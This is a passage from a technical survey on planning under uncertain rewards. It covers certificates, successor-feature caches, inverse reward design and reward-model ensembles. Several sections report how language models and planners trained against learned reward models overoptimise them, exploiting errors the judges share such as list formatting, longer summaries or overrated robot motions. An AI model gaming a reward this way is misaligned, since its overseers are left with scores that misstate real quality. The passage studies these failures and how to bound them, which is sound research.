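A ceiling at one weighting says nothing directly about another, but several ceilings together do. Suppose the planner has solved the weightings w₁, …, wₘ, with best scores b₁, …, bₘ, and a new weighting is a combination w = α₁w₁ + … + αₘwₘ in which no α is negative. Any plan with value vector V then satisfies

w · V = α₁(w₁ · V) + … + αₘ(wₘ · V) ≤ α₁b₁ + … + αₘbₘ.

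The right-hand side is an upper bound on every plan's score at the new weighting. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that scoring a known plan on a new reward only requires changing the weights, so the prepared plans provide the lower bound. The planner therefore only has to add the list of αs to extend a certificate to a new weighting.

In the mine, A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (6, 6). In the first row of the table, the planner has solved only the two corners. In the other rows, it has also solved equal weights and found C.

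| New weighting | Best score in the prepared set | Ceiling | Gap | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), corners only | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| (0.75, 0.25), after finding C | 7.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4), after finding C | 6 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first row the gap is five times the true regret, but no tighter bound follows from the two corner scores alone, because a site yielding (10, 10) would also score 10 at each corner. Solving at equal weights rules out such a site, because the best score at those weights is 6. At (0.75, 0.25), the ceiling of 8 is again the tightest possible, since a site yielding (10, 2) would be consistent with all three solves.

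The ceiling for a weighting depends on which combination is used. The weighting (0.75, 0.25) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which gives a ceiling of (10 + 6)/2 = 8. It is also a mixture of the two corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives a ceiling of 10. Both ceilings are valid, so the planner should look for the combination that gives the lowest one.

### Reusing plans for a new reward

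*Policy Caches with Successor Features* (Nemecek and Parr, 2021) uses these bounds to decide when to plan again. A policy cache is a store of finished plans, and successor features are value vectors kept for each state and action. When a new reward arrives, a linear programme finds the combination of solved rewards that gives the lowest upper bound. The agent learns a new plan only if the gap between the upper and lower bounds, divided by the lower bound, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the mining company would plan again in the table's first row, where the ratio is 100%, and reuse plan A in the second, where it is 6.7%.

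The theorem behind the rule assumes that all tasks share the same transition probabilities and that the new reward is a combination of solved rewards with no negative coefficients. The coefficients need not sum to one, but if any is negative, the inequality can fail. For example, applying the rule from the mine's corners to the weights (1, −0.2) would give a ceiling of 10 − 2 = 8, although A scores 10.

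Nemecek and Parr tested the rule on three simulated tasks. In a grid where an agent collects objects, with 12 solved rewards and 1,573 new ones, a threshold of 10% avoided about two-thirds of the new plans. In a grid with seven kinds of terrain, a threshold of 1% cut the number of stored plans by about a third. In the third task, where a robotic arm taps targets, the first few plans were already close to the best for most new rewards, so raising the threshold barely lowered the guaranteed scores. But the ceilings stayed high, so the bounds did not show how good the plans were, much like the mining company's bounds with only the corners solved.

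The theorem also covers value vectors with errors by lowering the lower bound and raising the upper bound. The experiments used the bounds without these corrections to decide whether to learn a new plan. Neural networks estimated the arm's value vectors, so the threshold in that experiment is a sensible guide but not a proven guarantee.

Earlier bounds relied on the distance from the new weights to the nearest solved ones. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) bounds the loss from reusing plans by that distance multiplied by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Nemecek and Parr show that a bound computed from the reward functions alone cannot be much tighter. Interpolation does better because it also uses the best scores already computed, and its ceiling was far lower in the object-collecting grid. Parr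 (1998) had already used a similar surface over solved points in *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, adding plans until the cache was provably within a chosen error. There, the values of neighbouring parts of the problem took the place of the weights, as they later did in Pareto caching.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions one at a time. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) uses optimistic linear support to build a complete cache before any new rewards arrive. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, keep the shared transitions but let the new reward be a non-linear function of the old ones at each step. Some of their bounds need no further planning:

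| New reward at each step | What the solved rewards prove about its best score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, no negative weights | At most the same weighted sum of the old best scores |
| Smallest of the old rewards | At most the smallest old best score |
| Largest of the old rewards | At least the largest old best score |

In the mine, the second row gives a ceiling of 10 for a company that is paid only for its scarcer mineral. The best achievable value is 6, from C. A lower bound requires solving another MDP, whose reward measures how far the first estimate is from satisfying the Bellman equation. This MDP has as many states and actions as the original, so finding the lower bound exactly may take as long as planning for the new reward.

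Adding up the smallest reward at each step can give a lower score than totaling each motive's rewards over the whole plan and taking the smallest total. For example, a plan that earns (4, 0) and then (0, 4) without discounting scores 0 under the step-by-step rule, but its totals are (4, 4), so its smallest total is 4. The step-by-step score never exceeds the smallest total, so it is a safe but possibly very loose lower bound on the plan's worst-case value.

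*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that tasks share transitions, provided that both rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. Its bound adds two penalties for mismatched transitions. The first is small if a single stored task resembles the new one in both reward and transitions, but the second is small only if every stored task has similar transitions. This is because the agent chooses each action by comparing all its stored plans, so a misleading estimate from any one of them can determine the choice.

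These penalties grow quickly. Suppose γ = 0.9, the features and weights have length one, and a stored task has exactly the right reward. If every stored task's next-state probabilities differ from the new ones by a total of 0.01, the bound on the loss is 20. Scores in this example lie between −10 and 10, so no plan could lose more than 20 even without the bound. The method worked better than its bound suggests on a small grid with unfamiliar slip probabilities and step costs, where it chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for a method that ignored the change in transitions. The agents in this test received the true parameters of each new task, which a deployed planner would have to estimate.

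### Certificates for thresholds

Designers who can't agree on a weighting may still agree on a threshold for each motive. They might require a system to reach its goal with probability at least 0.9 and keep the probability of an error below 0.2. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) provide evidence either that some plan meets all the thresholds or that no plan does. They call this evidence a Farkas certificate, after a result in linear algebra that implies exactly one of the two kinds exists.

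If a suitable plan exists, the certificate is a list of its visit frequencies. The checker confirms that the frequencies balance and produce totals that meet the thresholds. Suppose the mining company wants an average of at least 7 units of the first mineral and 4 of the second. Choosing A with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4 gives (7, 4.5), so these two probabilities prove that a suitable plan exists.

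If no plan is good enough, the certificate is a weighting, together with a ceiling for each state. Suppose the company raises its thresholds to (7, 5). Under the weighting (0.6, 0.4), the thresholds score 4.2 + 2 = 6.2, but no site scores more than 6. A plan that met both thresholds would score at least 6.2, so no such plan exists, even with randomisation. Not every weighting shows this. At equal weights the thresholds score 6, the same as C, so such a plan isn't ruled out. A weighting that works always exists because the achievable vectors form a convex set, and a flat surface can separate any point outside such a set from everything inside it.

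Both kinds of certificate can prove something about weightings that nobody has tried. A plan that meets the thresholds (7, 4) scores at least 7w₁ + 4w₂ under every weighting, so it never scores less than 4. A single separating weighting can also prove that no plan has a better worst case than a cautious choice such as C. Under equal weights, no plan scores more than 6, so no plan can have a worst-case value above 6, which is C's.

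Verification programs have contained bugs, which is one reason to want evidence that a simpler program can check. A plan alone would be weaker evidence, because the checker would still have to compute the plan's probabilities. A standard algorithm that searches by weightings produces the separating weighting and its ceilings with almost no extra computation. The visit frequencies require a further calculation after the algorithm has found that the thresholds are achievable.

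*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to requirements on endless behaviour, such as visiting a charging station again and again. A certificate must then also prove which requirements the system can satisfy together in the regions where it may stay forever. The certificate's size grows linearly with the model's size but exponentially with the number of requirements. The hard part is proving that the system can't satisfy a set of requirements together in such a region, and unless NP equals coNP, some of these proofs have to be long.

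They built the method on an existing verification program, Storm, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Finding the regions is a common first step in such work, and certifying it added less than 25% to the running time for about 88% of 167 models. A few models, with more than 15 million states or very many regions, took almost twice as long or exceeded the ten-minute limit. In 165 tests of complete queries, a certified answer often took at most twice as long as an uncertified one, although some took much longer. Checking a threshold answer is therefore practical in many cases, as long as the list of requirements is short.

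### Learning the transitions as well

All these certificates take the transition probabilities as given. A planner that has to learn them by trial and error can offer only bounds that hold with high probability, and it needs data that serve every reward at once. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, start with M known reward functions and an MDP whose transitions are unknown. Each episode lasts H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The aim is to find, for every reward, a plan within ε of the best. Their algorithm gives each reward an equal share of the exploration at first, and then works in phases:

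1. Compute an optimistic estimate of the best score for each reward, using the transitions recorded so far plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits.
2. Draw a reward at random according to the current shares, run the plan that looks best for it, and record the transitions for use with all the rewards. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times.
3. Run each of the plans from step 2 eight more times to collect fresh records.
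4. Use only the fresh records to compute a conservative estimate for each reward's plans. If an action has n fresh records, multiply the estimated value of what follows it by n/(n + 1). If the phase visited it too rarely, count nothing after it.
5. Multiply each reward's share by exp(gap/H), where the gap is the optimistic estimate minus the conservative one. Rescale the shares to sum to one and start the next phase.

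Suppose two rewards have equal shares, H is 6, and the gaps are 3 and 0. The first share is multiplied by about 1.65, and after rescaling the shares are 62% and 38%. The planner then explores more for the first reward, where uncertainty is greater. At the end, it returns for each reward a random mixture of all the plans it computed for that reward.

The number of episodes needed is proportional to log M, apart from other logarithmic factors, while learning about each reward separately would multiply it by M. The records describe transitions, which are the same whatever the reward, so one episode can improve all M estimates. The shares add little to the number of episodes because they grow by multiplication. A reward starts with a share of 1/M, but if its gap stays large, its share becomes large after only about log M phases. Making the guarantee hold for all M rewards at once also increases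 the number of episodes only logarithmically in M, since the chance of a misleading sample falls exponentially as data accumulate.

The gap between the optimistic and conservative estimates in a single phase is not a certificate, because the conservative estimate can exceed the true value. The optimistic estimates are very likely to be valid upper bounds. Chen and Zhang prove that the conservative estimate does not exceed the true value on average, and that its total excess over all phases is small. This weaker property is enough for the final guarantee, and it requires far fewer fresh episodes than a strict lower bound in every phase.

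In a test on random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps, raising the number of rewards from 4 to 128 increased the estimated number of episodes needed from 1,240 to 3,153, which is 2.54 times as many episodes for 32 times as many rewards. The algorithm needed the fewest episodes of five methods at 10 of the 11 numbers of rewards tested. The log M growth in episodes, where M is the number of rewards, is close to the best possible until log M reaches the number of states. Beyond that point, exploring thoroughly without using the rewards is as good or better.

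For a planner with a grid of weightings, M grows quickly as designers add motives. With a step of 0.1, going from two motives to ten makes the grid more than 8,000 times as large, but log M grows only by a factor of 4.8, so the number of episodes needed remains moderate. The amount of computation becomes large, because step 1 calculates an estimate for every reward before every episode. Chen and Zhang leave open whether an algorithm could exploit relationships among the rewards, such as all of them being weightings of the same ten motives.

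More episodes also can't make up for a coarse grid. If each plan is within ε of the best at its own weighting, its regret at another weighting is at most ε plus the distance bound. With ten motives and values between 0 and 10, the distance bound is 5.0. Interpolation can give a better bound here too, using the optimistic estimates in place of the exact best scores.

### Drawing weightings at random

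Designers who can accept a small chance of failure can test a plan on random weightings instead of a grid. They choose a distribution over weightings and define a pass, for example a score of at least 5 or a regret of at most 1. They fix the plan, then test it on 300 weightings drawn independently from the distribution. A plan that fails on more than 1% of the distribution passes each draw with a probability below 0.99, so it passes all 300 with a probability below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the plan passes every draw, the designers can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1% of the distribution.

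This calculation doesn't involve the number of motives, the number of states or the way the planner found the plan. Testing a score takes one weighted sum per draw. Testing regret also requires the best score at each draw, but an interpolated ceiling can replace it. If the plan's score is within 1 of the ceiling, its regret is at most 1.

The calculation is not valid if the planner chooses the plan after seeing the draws. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate plans, each of which fails on 2% of the distribution, independently of the others. Each plan has only a 0.23% chance of passing all 300 draws, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one will. A planner that searches for a plan with a perfect record will therefore probably find one, even though every candidate fails more often than the test was meant to allow.

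For a finite list of plans, the designers can add up the risks. With 1,000 candidates, they need 986 draws instead of 299 to keep the total risk below 5%. Randomised plans form a continuum, so their risks can't be added up this way. The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with sampled constraints, handles this case when the problem is convex. Suppose the planner looks among all randomised plans for the one with the highest worst-case value over N drawn weightings. It chooses n + 1 numbers: the n entries of the value vector and the worst-case value itself. At most n + 1 of the draws then determine the solution. Removing any of the others would leave it unchanged, and those others act much like independent tests.

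The resulting theorem says that the chance of choosing a plan that scores below its sampled worst case on more than a fraction ε of the distribution is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), for i from 0 to n,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i draws out of N. This is the probability that an event with probability ε happens at most n times in N trials. The table shows how many draws keep the risk below 5% when ε is 1%.

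| How the planner chooses the plan | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the draws | 299 |
| From a list of 1,000 plans, after seeing them | 986 |
| From all randomised plans, two motives | about 630 |
| From all randomised plans, ten motives | about 1,700 |

The number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of motives, far more slowly than the size of a grid. The theorem doesn't cover a search restricted to deterministic plans, because their value vectors don't form a convex set. In that case the planner can choose a plan using one set of draws and test it on 300 new ones. Chen and Zhang's fresh records in step 3 serve a similar purpose, since the algorithm has already fixed the plans it evaluates with them. If a plan fails its test and the designers revise it, they need new draws for the next test, and each attempt adds to the total risk that a bad plan passes by chance.

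With linear scoring, a single plan that passes at every drawn weighting is also certain to pass at every mixture of those weightings, by the same argument that made the corners sufficient. With two motives, these mixtures include every weighting between the smallest and largest weight drawn. With ten motives, the mixtures of 300 uniform draws still leave out most of the possible weightings, and only the probabilistic guarantee applies to those.

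That guarantee also depends on the distribution from which the weightings are drawn. If the designers draw uniformly from all weightings of ten motives, a particular motive gets more than half the weight only about 0.2% of the time. A plan that fails badly under exactly those weightings would pass all 300 draws more often than not, so a planner concerned with the worst case would need to test them deliberately.

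## Where the candidate rewards come from and where they fail together

The guarantees so far take the list of candidate rewards as given. A list protects the designers from a bad plan only if at least one candidate gives that plan a low score. If every candidate overrates the plan, it can have the highest worst-case value and no regret. Searching makes this more likely, because a planner that looks for high scores tends to find plans that its candidates overrate. The candidates' scores need to differ on those plans in particular, and whether they do depends on how the designers obtained the candidates.

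### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that people write a reward with particular situations in mind. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered. The training world had no lava, so giving lava a reward of −10, 0 or 10 would have produced the same behaviour there, and the reward Alice wrote is therefore no evidence of how she values lava.

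Inverse reward design expresses this as a probability. Let φ be the value vector that the robot earns in the training world by following the written reward. The method assumes that a designer with true weights w chooses this written reward with a probability proportional to exp(β w · φ), where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ) / Z(w).

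Here P(w) is the prior probability of w, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. The lava entry of φ is zero for all of these rewards, so the weight on lava keeps its prior distribution. The weights on dirt and grass affected behaviour in training, so the method can learn about them.

Samples from this distribution form a finite set of candidates, and the robot picks the route with the best worst-case score. Suppose a dirt route scores −5 under every sample, while a shortcut scores −2 plus the weight on lava. If the sampled lava weights run from −10 to 10, the shortcut's worst score is −12 and the robot stays on the dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

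A planner can score a route using the sampled reward that gives the lowest total for the whole route, or using the lowest-scoring sample separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious, but it was much more robust in the paper's tests, probably because it needs fewer samples. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains, and each of 20 samples has a 10% chance of penalising each terrain, independently. The step-by-step version has a 77% chance of penalising both terrains, because a different sample can penalise each one. The whole-route version needs a single sample that penalises both, and the chance of having one is only 18%. The worst case also depends on where each candidate reward's zero point is set, and setting it so that average behaviour in training scores zero worked best.

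In simulated grids where 5% of the test cells were lava, this robot avoided lava more reliably than one that followed the written reward literally. One version had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one indicated grass and the other indicated a target. Candidates that relied on either sensor fitted the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors indicated. In a harder version, the designer had no lava feature, and the robot received 50 raw numbers for each cell. The method still worked well when the written reward was a linear function of those numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava cells as targets, and the candidates, which were linear in the raw numbers, could not easily reproduce its behaviour.

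The candidates can still share an error. If the prior gives no weight to anything close to the true reward, no sample will be close to it. The method also assumes that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones. Suppose the training world contains flower beds, and Alice fails to notice the robot driving over them. With a large β, the method would treat this as strong evidence that she does not mind, and almost every sample would allow it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions for the designer, but the answers also only select among rewards that the prior allows.

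### Two sources that disagree

Candidates can also come from different kinds of evidence. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of someone who asks for avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Multiplying probabilities, the standard way to combine evidence, can go badly wrong when one source is confident and mistaken. Suppose one source gives cake a probability of 94.9%, toast 0.1% and pasta 5%, while the other swaps the figures for cake and toast. Multiplying and rescaling gives pasta 57%, although neither source gave it more than 5%.

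Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer a broader set of rewards. In one of their models of error, each weight in each source has a small, independent chance of being wrong. If two sources differ on a weight, one of them is probably right, so the set should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. With sources (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), this adds (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Averaging the sources would never produce either, because the first two weights of any average sum to 1. If the sources differ on ten weights, the set has 1,024 members.

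However, if both sources give a feature the same weight, every member of the set has that weight, right or wrong. Suppose a delivery robot's plans have three features: parcels delivered, noisy trips and lawns crossed, with true weights (1, −1, −3). A written reward gives (1, 0, 0), and a reward inferred from people's past choices gives (1, −2, 0). The two rewards differ on noise, but both give lawns crossed a weight of 0 instead of −3.

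| Plan | Features | Written reward | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road by day | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Road by night | (7, 2, 0) | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Lawns by day | (6, 0, 2) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Crossing the lawns has the best worst-case value, 6, and the smallest maximum regret, 1. The two rewards assign this plan the same value. They assign different values only to the night route, which is the best plan under the true reward. A robot that treats such differences as a warning would therefore be cautious about the wrong plan. Adding a third reward with the same weight on parcels and a penalty of more than 1 per lawn would make the robot take the road by day.

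Krasheninnikov and colleagues list four properties that a set of candidates should have. It should cover errors in single weights, as above. It should also cover trade-offs between the sources. For example, one source may give most weight to a flight's price and the other to its length. If the options are 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9, each flight is best under some trade-off between the two. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most candidates should lead to it too. Finally, the behaviours that the two sources lead to should be about equally common among the candidates.

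Allowing for errors in individual weights can conflict with preserving behaviour that the reward sources agree on. In a simulated kitchen, a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. Two reward sources both give pasta a weight of 1, but one gives cake 3 and toast 0, and the other does the reverse. If the robot allows for an error in either weight of 3, pasta may be the best choice, so it should leave the flour alone until it learns more. If it trusts what the sources have in common, it can rule out pasta, make dough and then wait. In the experiments, the robot kept the flour only under the methods that allowed for such errors.

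The main method, MIRD, simulates the behaviour that each source leads to, mixes the two in random proportions, and finds a reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this gives a set of candidate rewards. A robot that follows any of them behaves on average like a mixture of the two sources, so its expected true return is at least that of the worse source. This assumes the planner chooses slightly at random, as the simulation does. In the delivery example, the written reward favours the night route and the inferred reward favours the lawns, so the robot is guaranteed an expected true return of at least 0. A variant, MIRD-IF, mixes the behaviours of all the weight-by-weight combinations. It covers more errors but preserves a shared behaviour only if every combination leads to it.

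### Reward models trained on the same choices

Developers of language models can obtain candidates by training several reward models, called an ensemble, on people's choices between pairs of answers. In an early test, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. A "gold" reward model again stood in for human judgement.

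Coste and colleagues first used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers, neither the lowest score nor the penalised average led to overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. The plain average did when they made a quarter of the training labels wrong. In PPO training, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced performance. But they note that the lowest score is a safe choice only if at least one reward model in the ensemble does not overestimate the true reward.

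Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found cases in which all the reward models in an ensemble failed together. They pretrained five networks and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data, but two models with different pretraining ranked different answers first, out of 16, more than half the time. For summarization, outputs selected with a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members had different pretraining.

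Some failures affected all members of the ensemble at once. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data for an assistant used a list format, but after training against the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and gave fewer numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by the way reward models extrapolate. Members may give different scores to answers like those in the training data, but training a language model against them moves its answers into regions where they all make the same mistake. For example, suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries in a dataset where most have 30 to 40 words, and each member learns to add between 0.08 and 0.12 points per word. Doubling a summary from 40 to 80 words raises the lowest score from 3.2 to 6.4, so even a planner that uses the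 lowest score will keep adding words.

Shared training data is one cause of shared errors, since every member learns from the same labelling mistakes and coverage gaps. Shared pretraining can also give the members similar representations of the answers. Using models from different developers should reduce both problems, but recent results suggest that many shared errors remain. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgement of four models: the one in training and frozen models from three other developers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose at first but fell with longer training, while the average judgement kept improving.

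### How much an extra member adds

If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of their average error is the same as for

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and a majority of 100 people set the correct answer for each item. On the main set of 1,000 items the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one would be expected. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.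 On two other sets the best single model beat the majority vote. Some items are hard for everyone, but Kohli estimates that this explains only 7% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and that of independent voters on the main set, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training a language model on a reward close to the true one also improves the true reward. It also derives how fast the average of reward models from different training runs converges. Averaging removes errors that vary between runs, but not errors common to all of them.

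Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores from an ensemble of judges can't alone reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives one answer 5 and another 7. The second answer may be better, or both may deserve 5 and every judge overrates the second by 2. The scores and the disagreement among judges are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence about quality can distinguish them.

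Averaging the judges' scores leaves some error, and a search favors answers whose average scores are too high. Assuming large errors are rare, if we pick the highest-scoring of K answers, its score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any error that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Here v measures the size of the error in the judges' average score. Going from 10 answers to 10,000 doubles this bound.

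In one test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and five judges chose among them. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, while a perfect judge would have done so for about 37%. Averaging beat the typical single judge, but neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement was reliably better than averaging. Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify a bound on the loss from selection, using two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated. With 80 pairs of answers, their bound was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

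### Goodhart in the planner

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise it. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested how far this applies to robots that plan with a learned reward model, which they call a scorer. At every step, their planner proposes 256 sequences of 20 actions by randomly varying what a cloned policy, one trained to imitate recorded behaviour, would do. It scores the sequences, gives each a weight proportional to exp(score/λ), and executes the first action of the weighted average. A gentle search uses λ = 3, and a hard search uses λ = 0.01, which puts almost all the weight on the top few sequences. The planner has the exact simulator to predict each sequence's outcome, so there are no world-model errors for it to exploit.

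The tasks included two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a robotic arm that had to open a drawer or slide a plate. For each walker, the scorer learned from 2,000 pairs of clips that crowd workers compared. The workers' choices matched the true ranking for 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of Hopper pairs. For the arm, the labels came from a simulated teacher that was right 86–88% of the time, or from Bakshi and Bose, who compared clips without knowing which was which. The table gives the average true return, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

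| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
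| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Cautious ensemble, hard search | 295 | 374 | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) | 406 (8 of 10) |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) | 959 (50 of 50) |

With a learned scorer, searching harder lowered the true return on all of these tasks. The return fell most on the drawer task with human labels, to 76% below that of the cloned policy. The scorers still predicted 75% to 97% of held-out labels correctly. Hopper is a partial exception, because hard search did worse than the cloned policy even with a perfect scorer. In a further task, opening a window, harder search helped with every number of labels tested.

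The scorer trained on human labels had the most accurate predictions, 97%, but led to the worst planning on the drawer. The arm made a pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle. The labeller could not choose in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they removed the 55 undecided pairs and ordered the rest correctly, hard search never opened it. Removing 55 pairs at random did not have this effect. Successful planning apparently depended on the scorer distinguishing plans that looked alike to the labeller.

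A planner uses a scorer to rank its own proposals, but held-out accuracy only measures how well the scorer ranks recorded clips. The scorer trained on 500 drawer labels had 88% held-out accuracy, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the proposals' true returns. The failures also occurred without exact information about the robot's state. A scorer that used camera images had 87% held-out accuracy, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

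### When no gain is certain

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on what a planner can guarantee in one round of selection. Let the score spread be the standard deviation of the learned scores across the proposals, and the error spread the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. An error that affects all proposals equally does not matter, because it does not change their order. If the planner multiplies the equal share of plan i by wᵢ, it moves a distance s, where s² is the average of (wᵢ − 1)². Then

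true gain ≥ estimated gain − error spread × s.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives this bound, with equality when each plan's overestimate is proportional to its extra weight. The same inequality shows that the estimated gain is at most the score spread times s. If the error spread may be as large as the score spread, no set of weights can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search.

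For example, if two plans score 0 and 2, their average is 1 and the score spread is 1. Putting all the weight on the better plan gives s = 1 and an estimated gain of 1. With an error spread of 0.6, the gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.4. With an error spread of 1, no gain is guaranteed, because errors of −1 and 1 could explain the whole difference between the scores.

Hard search needs a much more accurate scorer. If the planner puts all the weight on one of 256 plans, s is about 16. If that plan's score is 3 score spreads above the average, the guaranteed gain is positive only when the error spread is less than 3/16, or about 19%, of the score spread. The theorem also gives the weights with the best guarantee. They are zero below a cut-off score, rise linearly above it, and become more even as the error spread grows.

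This rule requires knowing the error spread. Estimating it from the disagreement within an ensemble of five scorers trained on the same labels gave a value too small by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average score (the "cautious ensemble" in the table) restored performance on the drawer task with simulated labels but barely helped with human labels. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the scorers' ratings differ when the planner reaches unfamiliar states that they overrate, but agree when it follows noise in the scores of similar plans.

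They therefore estimate the error from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer orders a share c of these pairs correctly, the estimated correlation with the true return is sin(π(c − ½)). When c is 0.75, the correlation is 0.71 and the error spread is 0.71 times the score spread. If c is 0.5 or lower, the planner does not search.

This calibrated search was the safest method they tested. On the drawer and plate tasks with simulated labels, it succeeded in every run and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. With human labels, it never searched. Running the cloned policy directly would have done better in these tasks, so the method prevented harm but gained nothing from planning. On Hopper, it beat the cloned policy. The guarantee covers only the selection at each step, and the estimate pools many states, so a particular state can be worse than estimated.

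Most of these tests ranked the 100 pairs by their true return, which a real robot would not know. When the person who had labelled the training clips ranked the pairs instead, the calibrated planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, it hardly searched and succeeded in all 10. If a labeller and the scorer overrate the same plans, the calibration will count their agreement as evidence that the scorer is accurate. Both people also called about 70% of the pairs ties, which made agreement on the remaining, easier pairs look better than it was. Correcting for ties raised the first person's result from 5 successes to 10, but it does not remove a bias that the labeller and the scorer share.

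Collecting labels on the planner's own episodes helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 recorded pairs, ran the planner with it, and then labelled 250 pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search with the new scorer averaged 834 on the drawer task, compared with 504 for a scorer trained on 500 recorded pairs. With a cautious ensemble, it averaged 975, succeeded in all 10 runs, and beat the cloned policy. The experiments used small networks in simulation, mostly with ten runs per result, and the human labels came from only two people.

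### Accepting only what every reward accepts

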